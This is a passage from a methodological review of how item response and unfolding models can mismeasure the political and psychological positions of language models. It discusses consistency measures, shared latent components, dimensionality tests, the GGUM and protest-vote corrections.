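Political scientists have the same argument about voters. A voter with a middling score may have no opinions, centrist opinions on most issues, or strong opinions that cancel out. As Aldahoul and colleagues summarise the dispute, Fowler and colleagues concluded in 2023 that most apparent moderates hold genuinely centrist positions on individual issues. Broockman and Lauderdale replied that this conclusion was an artefact of the statistical model, and that a mix of strong opposing opinions describes most American voters better.

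The argument is hard to settle with yes/no questions because they offer no centrist answer. Using a range of item locations within each topic helps. Given five tax proposals running from mild to extreme, a centrist on taxes accepts the mild ones and rejects the extreme ones, while a respondent far to the right accepts all five. If every tax proposal is equally extreme, the centrist's answers look random, and the researcher has to rely on averages over many questions.

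Free text allows neutral answers. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, put the users' questions to five newer models, and had three other language models classify the responses as liberal, conservative or neutral. In the 883 conversations with valid judgements from all three, Grok 4.1 Fast had a net liberal lean of 7.1 percentage points, close to the 6.3 points of the original GPT responses. But the judges classified 81% of the GPT responses as neutral and only 66% of Grok's. Grok leaned conservative on military topics and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. So language models seem to include both moderates that give neutral answers and moderates that mix liberal and conservative ones, although the judges often disagreed (their average Cohen's kappa was 0.38).

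### Measures of consistency that depend on the total

Aldahoul and colleagues measure each respondent's consistency by the variance of their survey answers, coded +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, and treat high variance as inconsistency. The variance averages 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.75 for weak partisans, and it is 0.79 for the median voter. The language models average 0.60, so the researchers conclude that the models are about as consistent as strong partisans.

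For answers coded this way, the variance is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of conservative answers, so it measures how one-sided the answers are. The median voter's variance of 0.79 means about 27% of answers were conservative, compared with about 18% for the language models. In the five-item quiz at the start, the voter and Model B each gave two right-wing answers, so both have a variance of 0.96 and would count as highly inconsistent, even though the voter's answers were orderly and Model B's were erratic.

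The same arithmetic applies to the paper's claim that instruction tuning makes a model's expressed ideology more coherent. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave 26% conservative answers, which implies a variance of 0.77. The tuned version gave 17%, which implies 0.57. The fall in variance follows arithmetically from the shift to the left, and any change that made the answers more one-sided would have produced it.

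As a second measure, Aldahoul and colleagues fit a 2PL to the survey answers and take one divided by the standard error of each respondent's θ, again treating a high value as a sign of inconsistency. Strong partisans score about 4.5, weak partisans 5.4 and the median voter 5.6. This reading looks backwards, since a high value means a small standard error, which normally means that the answers locate a respondent precisely. They defend the measure by arguing that the test provides the most information in the middle of the scale, where the item locations are dense, and the least at the extremes.

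That defence is correct, but it undermines the measure. Under the 2PL, two respondents who answer all the questions and have the same weighted sum S get the same position and standard error, and so the same 1/SE, even if one answers in perfect order and the other at random. In the 20-item quiz, the language model with ten economic and ten social answers has a 1/SE of 2.24, the same as a centrist who also gives ten right-wing answers, while a partisan who gives 19 has 0.97. The measure indicates how close respondents are to the middle of the items, and a survey with more extreme questions would make strong partisans look less consistent even if their views stayed the same.

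Missing answers would further distort 1/SE as a measure of consistency. If the median voter skipped half the questions, the information would roughly halve and 1/SE would fall from 5.6 to about 4.0 (assuming a standard normal prior and equally informative questions). That voter would still look more consistent than a strong partisan.

The agreement between the two measures therefore only weakly supports the conclusion, because both mostly reflect the same lopsided total. A better test is to estimate a position and a standard error for each topic and check whether the positions differ by more than their errors would produce. Phi 3.5 MoE would be a strong candidate for inconsistency on that test, but GPT-4o, which scores between −0.52 and 0.00 on all eight topics, would not.

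### A component shared by 45 questionnaires

The political surveys mix topics that a researcher can at least name in advance. In psychological questionnaires, however, answers to scales with quite different names may depend largely on one tendency that none of the scales is meant to measure.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, values and well-being, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, weighting the items by their loadings on its first factor or component, and then ran a principal components analysis on the 50-by-45 table of scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The shares for the raw answers could be quite different, because a weighted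 sum averages out some of the noise in individual answers and leaves out any further dimensions within a questionnaire.

To find out what the first component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers. For the 289 items they could match, answers to statements about inner life tended to rise with the component (r = 0.23), while answers to statements that are socially desirable to endorse tended to fall (r = −0.39). Both associations remained in a regression that included all six properties the students had rated. Of the items most closely tied to the component, one is about feeling overwhelmed by emotions when upset, and another is about considering coworkers friends. A language model can endorse the second only by answering as if it had coworkers.

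Plisiecki and colleagues also compared the models' answers under the neutral prompt with their answers when told to respond as a typical human. If some models avoid claiming experiences of their own, they should disagree less with other models when describing someone else's. The researchers gave more weight to items on which disagreement shrank under the human prompt, averaged each model's neutral answers using these weights, and found that this average correlated with the component at 0.86. Some of that correlation is expected because both scores come from the same neutral answers, which one component dominates.

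Plisiecki and colleagues offer a partial interpretation of the component, and the evidence supports it. The component is related to how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and to its tendency to give respectable answers, but the six rated properties together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to it. Scores also differ widely between models from the same developer. GPT-5.4-Pro has the lowest score of all, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 has 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro has −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 5.52.

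For a scale meant to measure a value, the important figure is its correlation with the component. The median absolute correlation across the 45 questionnaires is 0.73, so the component accounts for 53% of the variance in scores on a questionnaire with that correlation. Two models two standard deviations apart on the component would differ on average by about 1.5 standard deviations on that questionnaire. If the questionnaire were titled "benevolence", a reader would take this for a difference in benevolence, although much the same difference would appear on a scale for mindfulness or for difficulty in regulating emotions.

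This may affect value scales less than the median suggests. Thirteen of the 45 questionnaires correlate with the component at 0.5 or below. Only 11 concern values and attitudes, while many of the others cover feelings, symptoms or relationships. This mix favours a first component about inner life, much as 15 economic items and five social ones favour an economic reading of "right-wing".

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, also found that language models treat the two kinds of item differently. Nine models took seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. They failed to give a valid answer to 27% of the items on emotional stability, but to less than 3.4% of the items on social dominance or opposition to equality. The latter two dimensions were also among those that separated the models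 most. However, the models gave no valid answer to 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures moral values, so a questionnaire about values can evidently still contain items that models tend not to apply to themselves.

Social desirability remains a problem even for items that every model answers. The models in Shao and colleagues' study all scored high on prosocial measures and low on dominance, moral disengagement and harmful intent. A low dominance score could reflect a general tendency to give egalitarian answers or a tendency to choose whatever sounds acceptable, and the scale can't separate the two if the egalitarian answer is always the acceptable one. This would be less of a problem with policy questions on which both answers are respectable, or with items that make the model choose between two equally acceptable statements.

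### Counting dimensions

The size of the first component doesn't show whether the items are unidimensional. In the survey used by Aldahoul and colleagues, it accounts for 32% of the variation, a share that a single dimension could produce. If 46 items fit the 2PL perfectly, with discriminations of about 1.6 and locations at the average respondent, the first component would account for about a third of the variation, and the rest would come from the chance element in yes/no answers.

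A more informative check compares the later components with what noise would produce. Principal components analysis of standardised items gives each component an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it explains. Parallel analysis compares these eigenvalues with those from random datasets that have the same number of rows and columns. The researcher keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

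How much variance a component must explain to stand out from noise depends largely on the number of respondents. In random answers to 46 questions, the largest component explains about 2.3% of the variance with 60,000 respondents and about 9% with 41. A second component that explains 6% would be clear evidence of another dimension among 60,000 voters, but could easily be noise among 41 language models. If models from the same family answered so similarly that the 41 were equivalent to only 12 independent models, noise alone could produce a component of about 18%. By the same kind of calculation, random scores for 50 independent models would give a component of about 8%. The second component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, at 12.0%, exceeds this noise level, and the third, at 6.8%, is close to it.

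Plisiecki and colleagues ran a parallel analysis within each questionnaire, using only the models that had answered every item. The analysis retained one dimension for a scale of social dominance, two for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has five foundations, and three each for the Schwartz values and right-wing authoritarianism. Each of these results rests on 31 to 39 models. For HEXACO, a personality inventory with 100 items and 31 complete respondents, the analysis retained 30 dimensions, which is the most that 31 respondents can produce and so isn't a credible count of the traits on which language models differ.

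A second test compares the fit of one-dimensional and two-dimensional models. Adding a dimension always improves the fit to the data used for estimation, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the added parameters. For 46 items, a second dimension adds 45 discriminations once the researcher has fixed one to stop the axes from rotating. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for such comparisons, the log-likelihood then has to rise by more than 45. That is a tiny improvement per respondent with 60,000 voters, but with 41 language models it is a rise of 1.1 per model, enough to make a typical model's set of answers three times as probable. The test can therefore easily miss a second dimension that exists among language models, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that one dimension is enough.

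Researchers should run either test separately on people and on language models, because a dimension on which only the models differ would barely show up in a pooled analysis.

### Models with more than one dimension

The direct remedy is to add positions. A two-dimensional version of the 2PL gives each respondent positions θ₁ and θ₂ and each item two discriminations:

log-odds of yes = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

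The language model with offsetting answers would then be to the right on one axis and to the left on the other. But the researcher has to work out what each axis means, and Gerrish and Blei point out that this is laborious beyond the first dimension. One way is to study the original votes, which the ideal-point model was supposed to summarise. The other is to look at which legislators end up close together, which requires already knowing how they vote on different issues.

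Assigning every item to a topic in advance avoids that difficulty. The simplest method gives each topic its own scale. A bifactor model keeps an overall position as well, with each answer depending on a general position θ_G that affects every item and a topic position θ_T that affects only items on that topic:

log-odds of yes = a_Gθ_G + a_Tθ_T − d

The model treats general and topic positions as uncorrelated, so θ_T describes how a respondent departs from its general position, θ_G, on that topic. Political researchers usually want to measure θ_G. With the questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues used, however, θ_G might measure willingness to claim experiences, and the topic positions would measure values. Which position a researcher should report therefore depends on what the items have in common.

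Gerrish and Blei take a third route. Their issue-adjusted model keeps one left-right axis and lets each legislator move along it depending on the subject of the bill:

log-odds of yes = a(θ + w₁z₁ + … + w_Kz_K) + c

Here w₁ to w_K are the shares of the bill's text that concern each of K issues, z₁ to z_K are the legislator's adjustments on those issues, and c is the bill's popularity. If a legislator has θ = −0.5, an adjustment of 1.2 on defence and adjustments of zero on the bill's other issues, the model places them at −0.5 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.4 for a bill that is three-quarters about defence. The shares come from a topic model, which infers subjects from word use. On a House resolution praising the volunteer programme AmeriCorps, the one-dimensional model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the issue-adjusted model got one wrong. Gerrish and Blei also report that the issue-adjusted model better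 predicted votes they had held back from the estimation. This is stronger evidence, because a more flexible model can't predict those votes better merely by fitting noise.

Because the shares add up to one, the answers alone can't separate θ from the adjustments. Adding 1 to θ and subtracting 1 from every adjustment leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Gerrish and Blei resolve this with a prior that favours few and small adjustments. Take a respondent at +1 on taxes, +1 on trade and −1 on abortion. Setting θ to 1 requires a single adjustment of −2, while setting it to the average, 0.33, requires three adjustments with a total size of 2.67. With a strong enough prior, the model therefore places this respondent on the right, with an exception for abortion. If there are only two topics, one economic at +1 and one social at −1, every θ between them requires adjustments with a total size of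 2, so the prior on θ puts the respondent at 0.

The adjustments also affect the predicted vote only through *a*, the bill's left-right discrimination. If the left and the isolationist right vote together against everyone else, *a* may be close to zero, so even a large adjustment on foreign policy barely changes the predicted vote. A model with a second dimension would predict votes on that bill better.

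The table shows what each remedy adds to a one-dimensional 2PL for a survey with eight topics.

| Remedy | Extra numbers per respondent | Extra numbers per item | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dimension | 1 | 1 | Constraints on the axes and an interpretation of them |
| Separate scale for each topic | 7 | 0 | A topic for each item |
| Bifactor model | 8 | 1 | A topic for each item |
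| Issue adjustments | 8, most of them near zero | 0 | Topic shares for each item |

Models with more than one dimension estimate more unknowns from the same answers. With 46 questions and eight topics, each topic has about six questions. Six questions with discrimination a = 1.5, all located at the respondent's own position, give a standard error of 0.54, so the difference between two topic positions has a standard error of 0.77. A language model's positions on two topics would have to differ by about 1.5 units before a researcher could tell the difference from noise. Detecting a difference of half a unit would take about nine times as many questions on each topic.

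## When agreement does not rise steadily with position

An item's response function is monotone if the probability of a yes only rises or only falls from left to right on the scale. Every 2PL curve is monotone. This makes sense in testing, because more ability shouldn't make a right answer less likely. For roll calls, it follows from modeling a vote as a choice between two options that each have a position on the scale. When one squared distance is subtracted from the other, the θ² terms cancel, which leaves log-odds that are linear in θ.

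An agree-disagree statement has only one position, so a respondent can reject it from either side. A free-market liberal disagrees with "the state should own the railways and the power companies" because it goes too far, and a communist may disagree because it doesn't go far enough. If people agree with statements close to their own views, agreement peaks at the statement's position and falls off on both sides, which no monotone curve can describe over the whole scale.

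### A moderate who rejects every extreme statement

Suppose a quiz has eight extreme left-wing statements and four extreme right-wing ones, and a language model with moderate views rejects all twelve. Before fitting the 2PL, the researcher recodes (keys) the answers so that 1 is always the right-wing answer. The eight rejections of left-wing statements become 1s and the four rejections of right-wing statements become 0s. If every item has a = 1 and b = 0, the language model's estimated position is ln(8/4) = 0.69, which is right of centre. With four left-wing statements and eight right-wing ones, the estimate would be −0.69.

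The standard error is 0.61, so with twelve statements the 95% interval still includes zero. A longer quiz with the same mix of statements would only make the wrong position look more certain, as with the quiz that mixed economic and social items. Fixed scoring weights like those of the Political Compass have the same problem, because they also treat every step towards "agree" as a step in one direction.

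Part of the error comes from setting b = 0, which implies that a respondent at the centre would accept half of the extreme statements. Suppose a survey of people found that support for the left-wing statements drops to 50% at −2 and support for the right-wing ones reaches 50% at 2. With those locations, the twelve rejections give an estimated position of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.92, so the lopsided mix of statements causes less error. But a study that includes only language models may be unable to estimate the locations. If every model rejects a statement, the answers don't show where support for it would begin.

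A quiz with six extreme statements from each side would give a score of zero to both a moderate and a respondent who habitually disagrees with everything. Further extreme statements wouldn't separate the two, but a moderate statement such as "the state should run some services and leave others to private firms" would, because only the moderate would agree with it.

Reversed statements help only if the researcher chooses the right kind. A moderate rejects both "private firms should run all hospitals" and its polar opposite, "the state should run all hospitals", but accepts the negation, "private firms should not run all hospitals". *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* makes this argument about self-descriptions, where someone of average height can truthfully deny being tall and deny being short. In its data, people in the middle of a trait were the most likely to give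 answers to regular and reversed items that implied different levels of the trait, and this became less likely towards both ends. Rejecting two opposite statements is therefore weak evidence that a respondent is careless or inconsistent.

### The generalized graded unfolding model

Unfolding models allow agreement to peak. The most widely used in psychology is the generalized graded unfolding model, or GGUM, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin introduced in 2000. For a statement with two possible answers, it assumes four underlying reactions. From left to right along the scale, they are disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. A generalized partial credit model gives the probability of each reaction, with thresholds at δ − t, δ and δ + t. Here δ is the statement's own position, and t sets how far agreement extends on either side. The researcher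 observes only "agree" or "disagree", so the model adds the two inner probabilities together and the two outer ones. After some algebra, this gives

odds of agreement = e^(at) / (e^(a(θ − δ)) + e^(−a(θ − δ)) − 1)

For a statement with a = 2, δ = 0 and t = 1, a respondent at 0 agrees 88% of the time. Respondents one unit away on either side agree 53% of the time, and those two units away agree 12% of the time.

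When a respondent is far from the statement, one of the two exponentials in the denominator dominates. For respondents well to the left, the log-odds are approximately a(θ − (δ − t)), which is a rising 2PL located at δ − t. For respondents well to the right, the log-odds approximately follow a falling 2PL located at δ + t. The GGUM and the 2PL are therefore hard to tell apart if all the respondents are on the same side of a statement. This explains why monotone models can work for extreme statements, as in the calibrated version of the quiz, and why they work least well for statements in the middle of the sample.

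Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, regard two restrictions of the GGUM as serious. Its curve is symmetric, so it predicts that respondents equally far to the left and right of a statement will reject it equally often. The model also requires both extremes to disagree, so it does not suit a statement that both extremes accept and the middle rejects, such as "the political system needs tearing down". A researcher who recognises such a statement can reverse its coding before fitting the model. Otherwise the model tends to estimate a flat curve and treat the item as uninformative.

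The GGUM also doesn't by itself place the moderate in the quiz near the centre, because someone far beyond every statement on the scale would reject all twelve too. With the left-wing statements at −3, the right-wing ones at 3, and a = t = 1, the twelve rejections have a probability of 0.22 at θ = 0.37 and 0.93 at θ = 8. Only the prior on positions keeps the estimate near the centre. If the quiz also has a moderate statement at 0 and the respondent accepts it, that answer is nearly 800 times as probable at 0.37 as at 8.

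### Unfolding models built on voting

*A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* extends the roll-call derivation by giving "no" two positions, n₁ and n₂, on opposite sides of the "yes" position y. One is the status quo, and the other is a more extreme policy that some legislators would prefer to the bill. A legislator votes yes only if y beats both. With quadratic utility and Gumbel noise, the probability of a yes is

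p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a₁(θ − b₁)) + e^(−a₂(θ − b₂)))

Each a is twice the signed distance from a "no" position to y, and each b is the midpoint between that position and y, as in the 2PL. Because n₁ and n₂ are on opposite sides of y, a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs.

The earlier bill at 1, paired with a status quo at −0.5, gives a₁ = 3 and b₁ = 0.25. Pairing the same bill with a second "no" position at 3 gives a₂ = −4 and b₂ = 2.

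| Position | Chance of a yes, one "no" position | Chance of a yes, two "no" positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.02 |

Legislators at or below 1 behave almost as before, while those at 3 now vote with the opponents of any change. As the second "no" position moves further away, the last term in the denominator shrinks to zero and leaves the 2PL. A second "no" position at 10, for example, has practically no effect on anyone below 5. The 2PL is a special case, and one can estimate from the votes whether each bill's curve bends back. The two sides of the curve can also have different slopes, which the GGUM doesn't allow.

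Lei and Rodriguez's ordinal version applies the same idea to items with several ordered response options. For a five-option statement that appeals to the middle, "strongly agree" has one central position and each of the other four options has two, one on each side, for a total of nine. A separate switch for each item, estimated from the data, determines whether "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" belongs in the centre. With two options, moving one of the outer positions to infinity again gives the ordinary model, here in its probit form.

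### Fit on votes and surveys

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) named their paper *Ends Against the Middle* after cases where respondents at both extremes give the same answer for opposite reasons, as when a liberal and a conservative justice dissent from the same decision. They report that a Bayesian version of the GGUM outperforms standard methods on survey answers, Supreme Court votes and votes in the 116th House (2019–2020).

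*A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* makes the most extensive comparison, covering the 18 Houses elected between 1986 and 2020. It uses the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which measures fit with a penalty for flexibility; lower values are better. The voting-based unfolding model had a lower WAIC than the ordinary ideal-point model in all 18 Houses, and a lower WAIC than the GGUM in 14 of them.

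The extra flexibility lets the model fit both monotone and non-monotone voting patterns, as two votes from the first days of the 116th House show. On a resolution setting the terms of debate, all 230 Democrats present voted yes and all 197 Republicans voted no, and the estimated curve is monotone. On the House rules, three moderate Republicans joined most Democrats in voting yes, while three Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, joined most Republicans in voting no. The estimated curve for that vote is high for most Democrats and the most centrist Republicans and lower at both ends.

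For Supreme Court votes from 1937 to 2021, an unfolding model in which justices' positions drift over time fitted better than the standard Martin-Quinn model in most terms, though not in several between 1966 and 1980. The two models still ranked the justices similarly, especially over the last 40 years. A real violation of monotonicity can have little effect on estimated positions if it affects few items or respondents.

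The choice between a monotone and an unfolding model had a large effect in an immigration survey with 2,621 respondents and ten five-option items. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery had analysed the survey, and Lei and Rodriguez reanalysed it after correcting a coding error. One item proposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they learned English and paid a significant fine. Republicans could object to the legal status and Democrats to the conditions. The monotone graded response model had a WAIC of 77,064, compared with 69,431 for the GGUM and 68,591 for the ordinal unfolding model (lower is better). Its ranking of respondents looked unrelated to their party identification, whereas both unfolding models largely separated Democrats from Republicans.

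The survey was a favourable test for unfolding models, because its designers expected respondents at both ends of the scale to reject most of the items. Lei and Rodriguez checked whether each model could reproduce the rank correlations between the 45 pairs of items. Even the best model, the ordinal unfolding model, had 95% intervals that contained the observed value for only 29 pairs, compared with 24 for each of the other two models.

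### Protest votes

Some legislators vote against their own party's bills to express dissatisfaction. In November 2021, six left-wing House Democrats known as the Squad joined conservative Republicans in opposing an infrastructure bill because they wanted stronger commitments on a larger package of social spending. A monotone model treats their votes as evidence that they are less left-wing than other Democrats.

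A few of these votes can shift an estimated position a long way. Suppose a legislator votes on 100 bills, all with a = 2 and b = 0 after keying. With one right-wing vote, the estimated position is ln(1/99)/2 = −2.30. With five it is −1.47, and with ten it is −1.10. At −2.30 the chance of a right-wing vote is only 0.01, so each left-wing vote contributes −0.02 to the slope of the log-likelihood, while one right-wing vote contributes 1.98, enough to offset 99 left-wing votes.

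*ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* deals with this by adding a shift term for each legislator on each vote, with a penalty that keeps most of the shifts at exactly zero. At the recommended setting, a vote gets a nonzero shift only if it departs from the prediction by more than three standard deviations of the noise. By the paper's formula, this corresponds to a prior belief that about 1.1% of votes are protests. A vote with a nonzero shift has little further influence on the legislator's estimated position. The response functions remain monotone, so this isn't an unfolding model.

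In the 116th House, the correction moved Ocasio-Cortez from the 0.475 quantile to the 0.032 quantile, where 0 is the most liberal member and 1 the most conservative. Democrats held about 54% of the seats, so she moved from towards the right of her party to near the left end of the chamber. Ilhan Omar moved from 0.430 to 0.020. Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican, moved from 0.755 to 0.989.

These new positions match the members' reputations, but that is weak evidence because the researchers designed the method to correct placements that looked wrong. Their simulations provide stronger evidence because the true positions are known. They generated votes by 395 legislators on 1,455 bills and reversed up to 80 votes for each of four left-wing members. With 80 reversals, about 5.5% of a member's votes, the ordinary method placed the four more than 0.6 units too far to the right, while the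 corrected estimates stayed within 0.2 units of their true positions. Without any reversals, the two methods gave similar positions. The researchers also checked 13 real votes that an earlier analysis had identified as likely Squad protests. The new method flagged nine of them. On the four it missed, other legislators' votes were also hard to predict.

The shift term and the unfolding models give similar placements but explain the votes differently. An unfolding model treats a vote against a mild bill as reflecting a sincere preference for something more extreme, and predicts that other legislators at the same position will vote the same way. The shift term treats the vote as an exception for one legislator on one bill. Roll-call votes alone are often not enough to show which explanation is right, although public statements about the vote may help.

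Adding a second dimension can also account for some of these votes. When the researchers fitted a two-dimensional model, the correction moved the Squad less, because the ordinary method could explain the protest votes by shifting Squad members along the second axis. An apparent second dimension among language models could likewise come from items that unfold on a single scale.

### What this means for language models

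There are clear examples of ends-against-the-middle answers among legislators and survey respondents, but the evidence for language models is indirect. Barmettler found that most models agreed with a centrist party more than with any other party on Swiss referendums, and Aldahoul and colleagues' judges classified most of the models' answers to political questions as neutral. Both results are consistent with models rejecting statements from both extremes, but neither shows how the probability of agreeing with a given statement changes with position.

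A language model might also reject extreme statements because its developers trained it to avoid endorsing anything strongly worded, rather than because the statements are far from its own position. It would then reject "only centrists can be trusted to govern" as readily as a demand to nationalise every company. Under an unfolding model, a respondent with a central position would tend to accept the centrist claim. Varying the strength of the wording separately from its political direction would distinguish the two explanations.

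Protest voting in the strict sense is less plausible, since a language model has no party leadership to put under pressure. A model told to play a left-wing legislator might still imitate the behaviour. The shift-term method would also be a poor remedy for widespread rejection of extreme statements. Its identification proof assumes that fewer than half of the respondents, and fewer than half of the items, have any shifted answers. If nearly every model rejects the extreme statements, most models would have shifted answers and the assumption would fail.

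The size of the risk depends on the question's format. A survey question about banning assault rifles comes close to a choice between two options with positions on the scale, the ban and current law, while a broad statement of principle doesn't. Resolutions can also cause trouble, even when the model sees the full text. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* (2026) gives language models the official text of General Assembly resolutions, tells them not to assume that they represent any country, and asks for one word: support, abstain or oppose. A model could oppose a disarmament resolution for demanding too much or too little, and its one-word answer would be the same. Asking for the reason in a separate run would help distinguish these cases, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

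### Testing for a peak

The simplest check is to plot agreement with an item against the rest score, which is the respondent's total on all the other keyed items. The researcher groups respondents by rest score and computes the share of each group that agrees. For a monotone item, the shares should move in only one direction as the rest score increases, apart from noise. Shares that rise and then fall suggest that agreement peaks at an intermediate position.

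With 41 language models in four groups of about ten, each share has a standard error of up to 0.16. Agreement would have to fall by about 0.44 between two groups to be significant at the 5% level, so the plot would show only the sharpest peaks. The rest score also assumes that the other items are monotone. If most of them unfold, it mixes up respondents on the left, right and centre, as the graded response model did in the immigration survey. Ordering respondents by outside information such as party avoids this problem. Language models have no party, but a researcher can prompt one model to answer from a series of stated positions between far left and far right. The answers show how the model portrays people with those positions, which may differ from how models that hold those positions would answer.

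Another check needs only one respondent. The researcher writes a series of statements on one issue, such as a top income tax rate of 20%, 30%, 40% and so on up to 90%, and asks whether each rate would be right. A respondent who accepts only the rates from 40% to 50% is agreeing only with statements close to its own position. Asking whether the rate should be "at least" each figure would produce a monotone pattern from the same views. Each series covers one issue and one form of question, so the researcher would need several before drawing conclusions about a whole questionnaire.

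Comparing the fit of a monotone and an unfolding model uses all the answers at once, but unfolding models are harder to estimate with few respondents, which is the main objection to them. The voting-based version has four parameters per item and the 2PL has two, so 46 questions require 184 item parameters instead of 92. With 41 language models, each item's four parameters must be estimated from only 41 answers. The falling side of a curve can be estimated only from respondents beyond its peak. If no language model in the sample is far enough to the left, the prior determines that side of the curve.

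Even large samples have few cases at the extremes. In the vote on the House rules, only three Democrats dissented. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) found that an unfolding model with normal noise made the curve fall faster among extreme Democrats than one with logistic noise, and argued that three dissenters hardly justified the steeper fall. In a sample of a few dozen language models, the choice of noise distribution could affect the curves for many items.

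Unfolding models can also leave it unclear whether a respondent is on the left or the right. Rejecting a centrist statement shows that a respondent is some distance from it but not on which side, so the estimate can have one peak on the left and another on the right. In the immigration survey, this happened for 61% of respondents under the GGUM and about 8% under the ordinal unfolding model, whose asymmetric curves retain some information about direction. The cause was the small number of clearly partisan items, so adding more respondents wouldn't necessarily help. Lei and Rodriguez advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of items that respondents at both ends reject.

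When there are too few language models to estimate the unfolding curves, a researcher can estimate them from a large human survey and then score the language models with those curves fixed. This requires the items to work the same way for people and language models, so it would fail for a language model that rejects strong wording whatever its direction. The researcher can also add moderate statements and negations of the extreme ones to the questionnaire. These make it possible to distinguish a moderate respondent from one that habitually disagrees, under either kind of statistical model.

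## When answers depend on each other

A respondent that says no to everything also breaks another assumption of the 2PL, local independence. Under local independence, once we know a respondent's position, one answer carries no information about another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_J | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(x_J | θ)

We relied on this when we scored the three-item test by multiplying p₁, p₂ and 1 − p₃.

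Respondents at 0.62 say yes 72% of the time to each of two items with a = 1.5 and b = 0. Under local independence, 51% of them say yes to both, 8% say no to both, and 41% split their answers. If the second item only rewords the first, 72% say yes to both, 28% say no to both, and nobody splits. Each item still gets 72% yes answers, so checking the items one at a time would not reveal the dependence.

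### Counting the same answer twice

Suppose a researcher enters each item of the three-item test twice, and the respondent repeats the same answers. Every factor in the likelihood now appears twice, so the log-likelihood doubles at every position. Its peak stays at 0.62, but the information doubles from 1.14 to 2.29 and the standard error falls from 0.94 to 0.66, although the repeated answers add no new evidence. With ten copies of each item, the standard error would be 0.30 and the 95% interval would run from 0.04 to 1.20, so the respondent would look significantly right of zero based on only three distinct answers.

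Repeating some items more than others also shifts the estimated position. If the researcher repeats only the item at 1, to which the respondent said no, the estimate drops from 0.62 to 0.30. The error can be larger when the study also estimates the item parameters, because two near-duplicates predict each other so well that the 2PL tends to give both a high discrimination. The estimated positions then depend heavily on one question.

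Most items overlap only partly. If answers to the k items in a cluster have a correlation of r among respondents at the same position, the true variance of the estimate is roughly 1 + (k − 1)r times the reported variance. A survey of 46 questions on eight topics has about six questions per topic. If r = 0.2 within topics, the true variance is about twice the reported one, so the 46 questions give about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the standard error should be about 1.4 times as large.

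### Why language models' answers depend on each other

If a researcher asks a language model several questions in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the prompt for the later ones. A model that has just opposed one tax rise may oppose the next partly because its first answer is in the prompt.

Separate conversations remove this influence, but they don't guarantee local independence. Suppose two language models have the same position, but one tends to agree with statements and the other tends to disagree. If we don't know which model we are questioning, its agreement with one statement raises the probability that it is the one that tends to agree, and so the probability that it will agree with the next statement. The first answer helps predict the second without having influenced it.

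Several tendencies can make answers depend on each other. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Option-order effects favour an answer because of its place in the list. Social desirability favours whichever answer sounds respectable, and a status quo preference favours leaving things as they are. Like a second policy dimension, each acts as an extra dimension that the 2PL omits, but it may be unrelated to left and right.

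Item format also matters. Contreras measured 12 behavioural tendencies in 25 language models, using both statements to rate and four-option scenarios. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so noise may explain part of this, but a large trait shared by both formats should still have produced a clearly positive correlation.

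### Respondents that ignore the content

The effect of these tendencies is easiest to see when we score respondents that ignore the questions. Suppose a quiz has 20 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0 after keying. In the balanced version, yes is the right-wing answer to 10 items and the left-wing answer to the other 10. In the unbalanced version, yes is the right-wing answer to 5 items and the left-wing answer to 15.

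| Respondent | Balanced quiz | Unbalanced quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Always says yes | 0 | −1.10 |
| Always says no | 0 | 1.10 |

On the unbalanced quiz, a respondent who always gives the same answer looks significantly left-wing or right-wing, as did a respondent with offsetting answers on a quiz with 15 items on one topic and five on the other. On the balanced quiz, all three respondents look like centrists, but this result depends on the items' locations. If every item had b = 1, all three would score 1 on the balanced quiz, because half their answers are right-wing and, under the 2PL, that is the expected share for a respondent at 1.

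Equal numbers of items in each direction may not be enough to cancel a tendency to say yes. If yes is the right-wing answer to ten items with discrimination a = 2 and the left-wing answer to ten items with a = 1, a respondent that always says yes scores 0.42 rather than 0.

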